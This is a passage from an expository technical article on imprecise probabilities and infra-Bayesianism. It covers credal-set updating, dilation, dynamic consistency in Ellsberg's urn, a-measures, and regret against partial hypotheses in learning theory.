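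Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities forbids this, and that probabilities should therefore be precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a rule that does forbid it, which Elga acknowledged in an erratum. Maximin also forbids it if the agent knows both bets are coming and chooses a plan for the pair, because accepting both yields at least 5 and refusing both yields 0. But an agent that does not expect bet B refuses A, because it could lose 10, and then refuses B for the same reason.

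### Learning from repeated trials

To learn, an agent with a credal set normally applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model of 1996 shows how this can take an agent from ignorance to a narrow interval. Suppose each trial either succeeds or fails, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The agent starts with a set of priors over this chance, all of which have the same weight as s earlier trials. The priors differ in how many of these imaginary trials succeeded, from almost none to almost all. After n successes in N real trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds lies between

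n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s).

With s = 2, 7 successes in 10 trials give an interval from 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.583 to 0.75. Before any trials the interval runs from 0 to 1, and after 700 successes in 1,000 trials it runs from 0.699 to 0.701. The value of s is usually 1 or 2, and a larger value makes the agent more cautious. With s = 1, the interval after the same 10 trials would be narrower, from 0.636 to 0.727.

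The interval narrows at the same rate whether or not the coin has a fixed chance of heads. Gelb's coin lands in alternating runs of heads and tails, each twice as long as the last. After 20 runs, the interval for the chance of the latest face is near two thirds and only two millionths wide, but the next million tosses all land on the other face. A credal set can therefore express ignorance about a coin's bias and still leave the agent badly overconfident if the coin has no fixed bias.

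### Dilation

Evidence can also widen a belief, an effect called dilation. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, one person knows nothing about some proposition P, and a second person knows whether it is true. The second person paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes whichever of "P" and "not P" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin lands with "P" facing up. The first person now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if P is true.

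Before the toss, every distribution in her credal set gave heads a probability of 1/2, independently of P. Bayes' rule now gives

p(heads | heads if and only if P) = ½ p(P) / ½ = p(P).

Since p(P) can be anything from 0 to 1, her probability for heads has spread from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval. The same happens if "not P" faces up, because the probability of heads is then 1 − p(P). White objects that the label seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. He also argues that if she knows her belief will be the whole interval whichever side she sees, it should already be the whole interval.

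The evidence is relevant. A precise Bayesian who is 90 per cent sure of P would become 90 per cent sure of heads on seeing "P", and the label leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 only for someone who gives P a probability of exactly 1/2. Defenders reply to White's second argument that the interval for heads is only part of her belief. After she sees "P", a ticket on heads and a ticket on "not P" together pay exactly 1. After she sees "not P", a ticket on heads and a ticket on P together pay exactly 1. The two observations therefore lead to different credal sets, even though the interval for heads is the same in both.

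This defence does not remove the practical problem. Before the toss, a maximin agent would pay 0.4 for a ticket on heads. Once it has seen either label, it would pay nothing, so it would pay a small fee to avoid looking at the coin before buying. A precise Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Infra-Bayesianism changes the updating rule so that the agent keeps to plans it made in advance.

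### Inertia

Complete ignorance can prevent learning altogether. In an example from Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly one tenth of them are. A person with no evidence either way has a credal set in which the probability h that all are green takes every value from 0 to 1. After n green draws, with each marble put back, a prior of h becomes

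h / (h + (1 − h) × 10⁻ⁿ).

For any fixed h above zero this approaches 1, but the set contains arbitrarily small values of h. A prior of 10⁻ⁿ⁻² rises to only about 0.01 after n draws. The set of posteriors therefore still covers the whole interval, and excluding the end points 0 and 1 doesn't prevent this. Rinard points out that the same is true after four billion green draws.

Walley accepted that a completely ignorant prior leads to a completely ignorant posterior, but replied that nearly ignorant priors can still allow learning. If h starts between 0.01 and 0.99, four green draws raise its lower bound to 0.99. The imprecise Dirichlet model is similar. Its priors together give no information about the next trial, but each has the weight of only s trials, so evidence soon outweighs it.

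Rinard also argues that complete ignorance does not justify the whole interval from 0 to 1. A person should be less confident of drawing green from an urn she knows nothing about than from one with a million marbles, all green but one. Every distribution in her set should therefore give green from the unknown urn a probability below 0.999999. But any exact end point seems arbitrary, so Rinard proposes to read an interval such as 0.00001 to 0.99999 as ruling out the values outside it, without implying that every value inside is part of the person's belief.

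However, near-ignorance does not fix a false hypothesis class. For the learner with two wrong coins, every distribution in the set still puts nearly all its probability on the same false hypothesis once the lead is large enough, as with a contamination class.

In *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models*, Martin (2026) keeps the ignorant prior and gives up Bayes' rule instead. He assigns each value θ of an unknown parameter a plausibility, which is the probability, if θ were true, of data that fit θ no better than the actual data do. He measures fit by dividing the likelihood of θ by that of the best-fitting value. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, a heads-probability of 0.5 has a plausibility of 0.34. The true value receives a plausibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5 per cent of datasets. The method gives useful answers without a prior, but the 5 per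 cent guarantee still assumes that the true distribution belongs to the model.

### Certainty of success

The philosopher Gordon Belot raised a different objection, that precise Bayesians must be certain of their own success. An agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning it repeats one finite block forever. The agent succeeds if its probability for "periodic" eventually moves to the correct side of 1/2 and stays there.

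Belot calls a prior open-minded if, after any finite sequence, some continuation would push this probability above 1/2 and another would push it below. Alternating between the two kinds of continuation gives a sequence on which the agent never stops changing its mind. The sequences on which an open-minded prior succeeds form a "meagre" set, which is small in a topological sense. Yet Belot proved that every open-minded prior assigns probability 1 to its own success, so an open-minded agent cannot be modest enough to admit that it may fail.

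Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, replies that an imprecise Bayesian can be both. He starts with an open-minded prior that puts half its weight on fair coin tosses and half on periodic sequences. He then lists a countable infinity of sequences, each of which would make someone with this prior switch forever between favoring coin tosses and favoring a periodic sequence. His credal set consists of all distributions that give half their weight to the original prior and spread the other half over the listed sequences.

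Suppose the data follow one of the listed sequences. At any time, some distributions in the set have put the second half of their probability entirely on other sequences that the data have already ruled out. Those distributions now give the same probabilities as the original prior, which keep crossing 1/2. So there is no time after which every distribution stays on the correct side of 1/2. Since each distribution gives the listed sequences a total probability of 1/2, the agent assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to its own failure.

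The set is still open-minded. Once the data have repeated a block twice and begun a third repetition, they rule out every listed sequence. All the distributions then agree with the original prior, whose probability can move to either side of 1/2 as more data arrive.

Weatherson's reply depends on counting the agent as successful only if all the distributions are right from some common time onwards. If each could become right at a different time, Belot's result would apply to each separately. Weatherson justifies the stricter test by comparing the credal set to a parliament, whose view can differ from that of every member. He concedes that this interpretation may make the dilation objection harder to answer.

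Weatherson also concedes that no rational person would hold this credal set. For example, it gives no probability to coins with a fixed bias other than 1/2, and the agent becomes certain of success again once it sees a repeating pattern. The construction proves that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible, which is all Weatherson needs. But the agent is modest because it expects to fail at least half the time, so the result does not guarantee that the agent will learn.

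### Why a credal set does not guarantee learning

Credal sets represent ignorance better than a single prior does, because they distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin about which nothing is known. Guarantees about learning are harder to obtain. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) proves a weak law of large numbers in Walley's framework. Such laws limit how far long-run averages are likely to stray from the agent's bounds, but "likely" here means likely according to the agent's own credal sets, which may not fit the world.

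In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) study what happens when an agent applies the same updating rule repeatedly. They prove that if the space of outcomes is compact and the rule is continuous, the rule leaves at least one credal set unchanged. Under stronger conditions this set is unique and repeated updating converges to it. But a stable credal set doesn't show that the agent has learned anything, since Rinard's completely ignorant credal set is also unchanged by every green marble.

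An agent that chooses its own data may also fail to learn because it never collects the data it needs. Suppose one lever always pays 0.5 and another, which the agent has never tried, pays either 1 or nothing. The agent uses the imprecise Dirichlet model for the untried lever, so its initial interval for the probability of a payout is 0 to 1. Its set includes distributions that make a payout arbitrarily improbable. Under these, each try earns almost 0.5 less on average than the known lever and has almost no chance of revealing that the untried lever is good. A maximin agent with any finite number of rounds therefore never tries it, and the interval stays at 0 to 1 even if the lever would have paid every time. E-admissibility and maximality permit the agent to try the lever but do not require it to.

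## How does an infra-Bayesian agent update its beliefs?

A maximin agent that applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in its credal set can abandon its own best plan. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, is a simple example. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 if the bet is correct.

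Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. The plan to bet on red is equivalent to a bet F that pays 1 on red or yellow, and the plan to bet on black is equivalent to a bet G that pays 1 on black or yellow. As in the original puzzle, G guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3 and F only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. If black had probability β beforehand, somewhere between 0 and 2/3, Bayes' rule gives

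p(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + β), p(black | not yellow) = β / (1/3 + β).

Red now has a probability of at least 1/3, while black may have a probability of 0, so the agent switches to red, even though it had already planned for everything it has learned. An agent that foresaw the switch would pay almost 1/3 before the draw to have someone make it stick with black.

The agent violates dynamic consistency, the requirement that a plan that was best in advance remains best when a situation it covers arises. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that this violation does not require extreme ignorance. In their version of the urn, with the colours renamed to match, the probability of black lies between 1/4 and 5/12. In advance, G is worth 2/3 and F is worth 7/12. After "not yellow", separate updating makes red worth 4/9 and black 3/7, so the agent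 still switches.

A second game shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose yellow pays nothing and everything else stays the same. The best plan is now to bet on red, which guarantees 1/3, while black guarantees nothing. Once the agent hears "not yellow", the same balls and bets remain in both games. A rule that depends only on what can still happen must give the same bet in both, so it contradicts one of the two plans. Economists call this restriction consequentialism. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences has to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) uses this choice as the starting point for an experiment.

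Separate updating, also called the generalised Bayes rule, keeps consequentialism. Caprio and colleagues still list it among the classical rules for credal sets. On AXRP, Kosoy traced its inconsistency to hedging. An agent that plans by maximin tries not to do too badly in any branch of the future, but if it updates separately, it then ignores every branch except the one it is in. In the first game, the prize on yellow hedged the bet on black, and the agent stopped counting that prize once it updated.

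### A scale and a constant

Infra-Bayesianism gives up consequentialism. Its agent remembers what it needs to know about the branches that did not happen, and for this it uses a richer object than a probability distribution. An a-measure (short for "affine measure") is a pair

(λμ, b),

where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is a constant. If f is a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on what happens, the a-measure values it at

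λ E_μ[f] + b.

Kosoy explained on AXRP that, of the two extra numbers, the scale records how probable the agent's current branch was in advance, and the constant records the expected reward in the branches that did not happen.

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures, which values f at its worst member:

E(f) = min (λ E_μ[f] + b), over all (λμ, b) in the set.

It must also value a guaranteed reward of 0 at 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 at 1. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

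Different sets can give the same values, because adding an a-measure that is never the worst doesn't change the value of any f. The full definition therefore adds every such a-measure to the set, along with some similar objects whose measures have negative parts. Two infradistributions then differ only if they give different values to some f. Kosoy prefers to describe an infradistribution by the function E itself instead of by a set. This function never falls when the reward rises, and it is concave, meaning that it values an average of two bets at least as highly as the average of their values. For an ordinary probability distribution, these two values are always equal. Gilboa and Schmeidler include this preference for hedging in their axioms and call it uncertainty aversion.

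### The update

Suppose the agent observes an event L, and let g be the reward it would have received if L had not happened. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the first step of the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here L is 1 inside the event and 0 outside it. The update keeps only the part of the measure inside the event, without rescaling it, and adds the expected reward from outside the event to the constant.

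In the second step, the agent renormalises the set. Let E(0) and E(1) be the values that the set now gives to rewards of 0 and 1 inside L. The agent subtracts E(0) from every constant, then divides every scale and constant by E(1) − E(0), so that a reward of 0 is again worth 0 and a reward of 1 is worth 1. The ranking of the bets does not change, because the agent subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every bet.

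In the first game, yellow pays 1. The distribution with black share β becomes a measure that gives 1/3 to red and β to black, with a constant of 2/3 − β. The two bets are now worth:

- red: 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which is 1/3 in the worst case
- black: β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3, whatever β is

These are the values that F and G had before the draw, so the agent bets on black as planned. The second step changes nothing here, because a reward of 0 is already worth 0 in the worst case, where there are no yellow balls, and a reward of 1 is worth 1 for every β.

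The same argument works for any infradistribution. After the first step, the value of a bet f under each a-measure equals the value that the plan "f if L happens and g if it does not" had under that a-measure before the update. The worst-case values are therefore unchanged, and so is the ranking.

The agent only needs to store two a-measures, the ones for β = 0 and β = 2/3, because the values change linearly with β and so the worst case is always at one of these two points. Aryal and colleagues point out that the first step is linear and so never creates new corners in the set. A program that starts with a finite list of corners can therefore update each one.

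If the agent starts with a single distribution, the update is Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent is sure that β = 1/3. After "not yellow", red and black have measure 1/3 each and the constant is 1/3. A reward of 0 is worth 1/3 and a reward of 1 is worth 1, so the agent subtracts 1/3 and divides by 2/3. Each bet is then worth 1/2, as under Bayes' rule. In general, subtracting E(0) removes the constant, and the divisor E(1) − E(0) is the probability of L. A Bayesian can ignore the prize on yellow because it adds the same amount to both bets. With several distributions, the prize adds a different amount under each one, which can change which distribution is worst.

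### The price of consistency

The updated belief depends on the agent's rewards as well as the evidence. If yellow pays y, then before renormalising, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 2y/3. The agent therefore bets on red if y is below 1/2 and on black if it is above, even though the size of the prize on yellow is not evidence about the ball's colour.

The change in belief can be drastic. If yellow pays nothing, a bet that pays r on red and k on black is worth r/3 + βk, which is lowest when β = 0, at r/3. Renormalising multiplies this by three to give r, so the agent behaves as if the ball were certainly red. If yellow pays 1, the lowest value is r/3 + 2k/3, and the agent behaves like a Bayesian who thinks black is twice as likely as red. If yellow pays 1/2, no credal set matches the agent's behaviour, because the renormalised value of a guaranteed reward of 0.2 is 0.3,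 while under any credal set that reward is worth 0.2.

The update can also depend on what the agent itself would have done. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the posts of 2020 in which Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Kosoy set out the theory, give an example with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in, and it assigns them no probabilities:

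| | Coin shows heads, agent says "heads" | Coin shows heads, agent says "tails" | Coin shows tails, agent says "heads" | Coin shows tails, agent says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the coin shows heads, separate updating makes the two answers look equally good, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But suppose the agent would have said "tails" if the coin had shown tails. That branch adds 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Including these amounts, saying "heads" has an expected reward of 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent should say "tails", because that guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5, while "heads" guarantees only 0.25.

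If it would instead have made the mistake of saying "heads" when the coin showed tails, the constants are 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" now guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing, so the answer reverses. (The agent cannot randomise in this example. If it could, a mixture of the two answers would do better.)

In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Kosoy discussed on AXRP, the reward in one branch depends on what the agent does in the other. Omega, the reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. After heads, an agent that considers only that branch refuses, because paying gains it nothing. The infra-Bayesian calculation gives each policy its own constant, $500,000 for paying and 0 for refusing. Paying is therefore worth $499,950, as it was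 before the toss. Because the constants differ between the options, they would not cancel even for an agent with a single distribution.

An obvious objection is that a belief about the colour of a ball should depend on evidence about the ball. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) takes as an axiom that preferences after an event depend only on the rewards inside it. It derives separate updating from this axiom and a few others, including a weak link between earlier and later preferences. If the agent, after learning that L has happened, is indifferent between a bet and a sure reward c, then beforehand it must be indifferent between c and a plan that gives the bet if L happens and c otherwise. The urn satisfies this condition. After "not yellow", a bet on red is worth 1/3, and a plan that pays 1 on red, 0 on black and 1/3 on yellow is also worth 1/3 beforehand. The condition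 does not ensure that the agent keeps its plan to bet on black, because yellow paid 1 in that game rather than c.

In *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, Fischer (2025) likewise holds that belief should depend on a person's total evidence and a fundamental set of priors, and the prize on yellow is part of neither.

A defender can reply that an infradistribution is meant for choosing which of the remaining actions best completes a plan that was chosen to be safe in every branch, not for judging the probability of red. The agent can still get a range for that probability by applying Bayes' rule to each of its original distributions. The range is 1/3 to 1, whatever the prizes are. Hanany and Klibanoff cite the economist Mark Machina for the general point that, once a person's preferences in one branch depend on what happens in the others, consistent updating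 has to take that dependence into account.

Kosoy also noted that an agent with an ordinary credal set can avoid updating by choosing its whole policy in advance and following it. The infra-Bayesian update leads to the same actions without a complete policy. This can save a lot of work, because a policy for 30 yes-no observations has to cover about a billion sequences.

The reply is a convincing defence of the agent's choices, but practical problems remain. The agent has to know how much utility it would have received in situations that never arose. Two agents with the same prior and evidence cannot share an updated belief if they have different goals, and an agent whose goals change has to update again from its original credal set.

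### Where the rule came from

Gilboa and Schmeidler published the essential idea in 1993, four years after their maxmin theorem. As Pires explains, the agent compares two acts after an event by going back to its original preferences and comparing two plans. Each plan follows one of the acts if the event happens and some fixed act h if it doesn't. Unlike a Bayesian's ranking, a maximin agent's ranking depends on h, so each choice of h gives a different update rule.

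Gilboa and Schmeidler argued that the best possible prize is a natural h for a pessimist, who is then disappointed that the event happened. With this h, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the event the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. In the urn, these are the distributions with no yellow balls, which is why black was twice as likely as red when yellow paid 1. But if h is the best prize in every game, the agent also bets on black when yellow pays nothing, although it planned to bet on red. Hanany and Klibanoff criticize all the earlier rules they examine, including this one, because each reverses the plan in at least one of the two games.

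Kosoy has called the infra-Bayesian update equivalent to the 1993 rule. This is right if h is the reward g that the agent would have received outside the event, but not if h is always the best prize. In the first case, both methods rank bets by the value of the same complete plans.

Using the actual reward takes the agent outside the usual models. Wang (2003) reports a theorem from the 1993 work about Choquet expected utility, a related theory in which the weights of separate events need not sum to the weight of their union. The agent's updated preferences still fit that theory only if h is the best or worst possible outcome. The same pattern appears in the urn example, where the updated belief matched a probability distribution when yellow paid 0 or 1 but matched no credal set when it paid 1/2.

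Hanany and Klibanoff found another way for an agent to update and still follow its original plan, using only credal sets. Their rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, and which ones depends on the choice the agent faces. In their urn example, if yellow pays 1, the agent keeps the distributions that give red a probability of at most 1/2 after the update. If yellow pays nothing, it keeps those that give red at least 1/2.

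Adding a third option, which pays 19/36 if the ball is either red or black, rules out using the single distribution with red at exactly 1/2 in both games. The best plans stay the same, but the agent follows them only if red has an updated probability of at most 17/36 in the first game and at least 19/36 in the second. No credal set meets both conditions. An infra-Bayesian agent needs to know only the rewards outside the event to rank any options inside it, including ones it had not considered in advance.

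The idea of a consistent update predates Appel and Kosoy's 2020 work. They added a-measures and the matching description by concave functions, which let the agent carry its belief from one observation to the next. Kosoy regards the connection to reinforcement learning as their main novelty. Economists had studied preferences over acts. Appel and Kosoy applied the theory to agents that are meant to learn about an unknown environment by interacting with it over many steps.

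### Weighted and Knightian mixtures

An agent with several hypotheses can combine them in two ways. In a weighted mixture, it gives each hypothesis a prior weight, and the value of a bet is the weighted average of its worst-case values under the hypotheses. In a Knightian mixture, it puts all the a-measures into one set without weights, and the value of a bet is its lowest value under any hypothesis.

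Suppose one hypothesis is that all 60 unknown balls in Ellsberg's urn are black, and the other is that they are all yellow. With equal weights, a bet on black is worth 1/3, the same as a bet on red, so the agent is an ordinary Bayesian and does not show Ellsberg's pattern. Under the Knightian mixture, the bet on black is worth 0. Every bet has the same value as under the original credal set, because the two hypotheses are that set's extreme points.

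Each hypothesis can also be a credal set. Suppose hypothesis A is that each toss of a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and hypothesis B is that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.3. Under both, the probability can vary from toss to toss in an unknown way. A ticket that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.6 under A and 0.1 under B. It is worth 0.35 if the two hypotheses have equal weights, and 0.1 in the Knightian mixture.

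When the agent observes an event, it updates each hypothesis in a weighted mixture separately and multiplies that hypothesis's weight by E(1) − E(0), the number used to renormalise it. For a single distribution this is the probability of the event, as in Bayes' rule. For a credal set it measures how much the agent's guaranteed reward still depends on what happens next, according to that hypothesis. Suppose the first toss lands heads and the agent would have received nothing on tails. The multipliers are then the lowest probabilities of heads, 0.6 and 0.1, so the weight of A rises from 1/2 to 6/7. If the agent would have received 1 on tails, the multipliers are the highest probabilities, 0.8 and 0.3, and the weight of A rises only to 8/11. If a hypothesis implies that nothing the agent does from now on can affect the agent's guaranteed reward, the multiplier is zero and the hypothesis drops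 out of the mixture.

A Knightian mixture has no weights to adjust, and this can prevent learning. Suppose the coin lands heads a hundred times, and the agent would have received nothing after any other sequence. The agent must now choose a ticket on heads or tails for the next toss. An agent with a weighted mixture would have nearly all the weight on A and choose heads, but an agent with a Knightian mixture chooses tails. A hundred heads is so improbable under B that any reward in this branch adds less to the expected reward under B than under A. B therefore remains the worst case, and tails is the better bet under B.

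To learn, an agent therefore needs weights on its hypotheses. On AXRP, Kosoy described the standard arrangement as a prior over convex sets, where the agent averages across the sets and takes the minimum within each one. The agent can then shift weight towards a hypothesis such as "every even-numbered bit is zero" without assigning probabilities to the odd-numbered bits.

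## What does it mean to learn a hypothesis that describes only part of the world?

Suppose that in an endless sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. A learner that knows this can get three quarters of the bits right. It tosses a fair coin to guess each odd bit, which works half the time, and then repeats the odd bit it has just seen. The copying rule is a partial hypothesis because it constrains the sequence but assigns no probabilities to the odd bits.

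Appel and Kosoy give a general definition for a learner that acts in rounds. A partial hypothesis M assigns to each action a a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. An environment is consistent with M if, whatever has happened so far, the outcome of action a follows some distribution in M(a). That distribution can differ from round to round and can depend on the learner's earlier actions. M is true if the actual environment is consistent with it.

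The maximin value of M is the best reward per round that someone who knew M could guarantee:

V(M) = max over actions a of min E_p[r(a, o)], with the minimum taken over p in M(a),

where r(a, o) is the reward for action a and outcome o. The regret against M after T rounds is

max of (T × V(M) − expected total reward), over all environments consistent with M.

In the bits example, suppose each round is one pair of bits and the reward is the fraction of the two guesses that are correct. Guessing the odd bit by coin toss and then copying the actual odd bit for the second guess earns an expected (½ + 1)/2 = ¾ in the worst case. Always guessing 0 for the odd bit earns only ½ in the worst case, because the odd bit could always be 1. The maximin value is ¾, so the benchmark over 10,000 pairs is 7,500. If a learner's lowest expected total across all consistent environments is 7,400, its regret is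 100.

This calculation assumes that nature chooses the odd bit without knowing how the coin will land, and M has to include that condition. If nature could foresee the coin flip, as Omega foresaw Bob's answers, it could always make the guess of the odd bit wrong, and the maximin value would be ½.

A round can also be a whole episode in which nature responds to the learner's moves. In the earlier tit-for-tat example, a learner that always defected had no regret against the best fixed action, even though it earned far less than a cooperator. Suppose each round is a game of ten moves, and M says that the opponent may open with either move but then copies the learner's last one. A learner that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 29 if the opponent opens by defecting and 32 if it opens by cooperating. The maximin value is 29. Always defecting earns 10 in the worst case, so its regret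 against M grows by 19 per game.

Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose each odd bit is also 1 with probability at least 0.8, whatever came before. The copying rule has a maximin value of 0.75, and this new rule has a value of 0.65 on its own, since the even bits could be anything. A learner who knew both rules could guarantee 0.9. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret against every hypothesis in its class earns, on average, at least about the highest maximin value among the true ones. If the class contains the two rules separately but not their combination, that guarantee is 0.75.

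### Does a universal prior already find such patterns?

If the odd bits come from coin tosses or any other computable process, the whole sequence has a computable distribution, and Solomonoff's theorem applies. But the theorem gives no guarantee if the odd bits have no computable source. Hutter asked in 2004 whether the universal predictor would still learn the even bits in that case, and experts could not answer the question for six years.

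Suppose a computable rule either predicts the next bit or abstains, and on a given sequence it predicts infinitely often and is never wrong. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that, at the positions where the rule predicts, the normalised universal predictor's probability for the correct bit converges to 1, with no assumption about the other bits. The result depends on the normalisation, which rescales the probabilities for 0 and 1 at each step so that they sum to one. Without it, they can sum to less than one, because the universal predictor is a semimeasure.

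The proof compares two quantities for a finite sequence x: the probability M(x) that a random program's output begins with x, and the probability m(x) that a random program prints exactly x and stops. The ratio m(x)/M(x) goes to zero as x grows along any infinite sequence. When a program reproduces the sequence so far and then prints the wrong bit, a machine can detect that bit and stop there, because the rule is computable. M of the wrong continuation is therefore at most a constant times m of it. Flipping the last bit of a sequence barely changes the length of the shortest program that prints it, so m is about the same for the wrong continuation and the right one. The wrong bit's probability is then at most a constant times m(x)/M(x) for the right continuation, which goes to zero.

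Without normalisation, convergence can fail even for the copying rule. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every even bit copies the previous one, but the predictor keeps assigning too much probability to the sequence ending. The failure is mild because the correct bit's probability stays above some positive constant, so a guesser that always picks the more probable bit eventually gets every even bit right.

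On the odd bits, an adversary could beat a guesser that always picks the more probable bit, so suppose the guesser instead draws each guess at random using the normalised probabilities. One computable hypothesis is that the odd bits are fair coin tosses and the even bits copy them. It may be false, but it has positive prior weight, so the predictor's total log loss over n pairs is at most 0.693n plus a constant. The loss on the odd bits alone is no greater, so the predictor gives the correct odd bit an average probability of at least one half in the long run. Together with the even bits, this guesser also gets at least three quarters right.

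The universal prior does find this kind of pattern, but no computer can run it and no one has proved how fast it learns such patterns. Lattimore and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the complexity of the rule might bound the summed shortfall on the selected bits. They also leave open the case in which the pattern is random, for instance if each even bit copies the previous one with probability 0.9. Their theorem covers only prediction, where the learner's guesses do not affect the sequence.

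In a smaller hypothesis class, filling in unknown bits with probabilities can hide a true pattern. Suppose a Bayesian has two full hypotheses. According to A, the odd bits are fair coin tosses and each even bit copies the bit before it with probability 0.95. According to B, each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.99 and the even bits are fair coin tosses. If every bit is 1, A's log loss is 0.744 nats per pair and B's is 0.703, because A does worse than B on the odd bits by more than it does better on the even ones. After 1,000 pairs the odds favour B by about e⁴¹, and the learner treats every even bit as a coin toss, even though each one has matched the bit before it. If "even bits copy" and "odd bits are nearly always 1" were partial hypotheses, the learner would not have to choose between them, because both are true.

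### Infra-Bayesian learnability

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the 2025 sequence of posts that includes Gelb's thought experiment about Bob and Ingrid, extends these definitions to agents whose actions can have lasting effects. In the sequence, a hypothesis starts from a set of environments. Each policy, combined with each environment in the set, gives a distribution over infinite histories, and the policy's credal set is the closed convex set containing these distributions. The agent judges a policy by its worst-case expected loss. The policy's regret against the hypothesis is that loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy achieves. For repeated independent rounds, this is the same idea as Appel and Kosoy's regret, with losses in place of rewards.

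Losses are discounted in proportion to γᵗ at step t, where γ is below 1 and the weights sum to one. As γ approaches 1, the weight spreads over a longer future, so early mistakes matter less. The first thousand steps carry 63 per cent of the total weight if γ is 0.999, but only 1 per cent if γ is 0.99999. A class of partial hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret against every hypothesis in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Some classes are not learnable because they contain traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a first move that leads to permanent "Heaven" under one hypothesis and permanent "Hell" under another.

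If the agent combines its partial hypotheses in a weighted mixture, the weights serve as its prior, and an infra-Bayes optimal policy minimises the weighted average of the worst-case losses. Such a policy always exists if there are finitely many actions and observations. If a countable class is learnable and every hypothesis in it has positive weight, the optimal policies learn the class. The proof has two steps:

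- Since the class is learnable, some family of policies has an average regret that goes to zero. (A finite number of hypotheses carries nearly all the weight, and the rest add almost nothing because regret is at most 1.) The optimal policies have an average regret at least as low.
- A hypothesis with weight w contributes w times its regret to the average, so its regret is at most the average divided by w. As the average goes to zero, so does the regret against each hypothesis.

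If the average regret is 0.0001, a hypothesis with weight 1/1,024 has a regret of at most about 0.1. Learning a hypothesis here means doing as well as someone who knows it, even if the agent never becomes certain that it is true.

A commenter on the sequence found it strange to assign probabilities to the hypotheses but take the worst case within each one, and asked what the probability of a partial hypothesis could mean if the truth is outside the class of full hypotheses. Kosoy replied that the class probably still contains a nontrivial partial hypothesis that the truth satisfies. One could start with a simplicity prior over full hypotheses that are too complex to use, and replace each with a manageable partial hypothesis that it satisfies. The original weights then give a prior over partial hypotheses. If many complex worlds satisfy the copying rule, that rule can receive their combined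 weight.

Kosoy also suggested reading the weights as a way to set how much regret is acceptable on each hypothesis, instead of as degrees of belief. Regret must be low on simple hypotheses but can be higher on complex ones, which naturally take longer to learn. A simplicity prior fits this reading well, because a partial hypothesis can be simple even if the world is not. A world that takes a million bits to describe has a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000) under the universal prior, while a true rule about that world with a 100-bit program could have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Kosoy added that the weights are optional, and that her papers bound the regret against every hypothesis uniformly.

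In the same comments, Pathak proposed a different notion of regret. It uses ordinary regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment, and requires the expected regret to be low under every prior in a credal set of priors over environments. This is Bayesian regret when the set contains a single prior, and worst-case regret over the environments when it contains all possible priors.

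Kosoy objected that this does not address realizability. In the bits example, the best policy for the actual sequence gets every bit right, including the odd ones, so a learner that makes full use of the copying rule still has a regret of a quarter of a bit per guess, forever. Infra-Bayesian regret is instead measured against someone who knows the rule but not the odd bits. Pathak agreed, writing that he had forgotten the original goal.

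### Predicting sets of labels

A partial hypothesis takes a simpler form if it lists the possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of predicting a car's motion without assuming anything about its driver. From a standstill, the car may stay still or pull away, but its acceleration is limited. Another example is a file of Python code. If it starts with "2=", the next symbol has to be "=", whereas many symbols can follow "2==".

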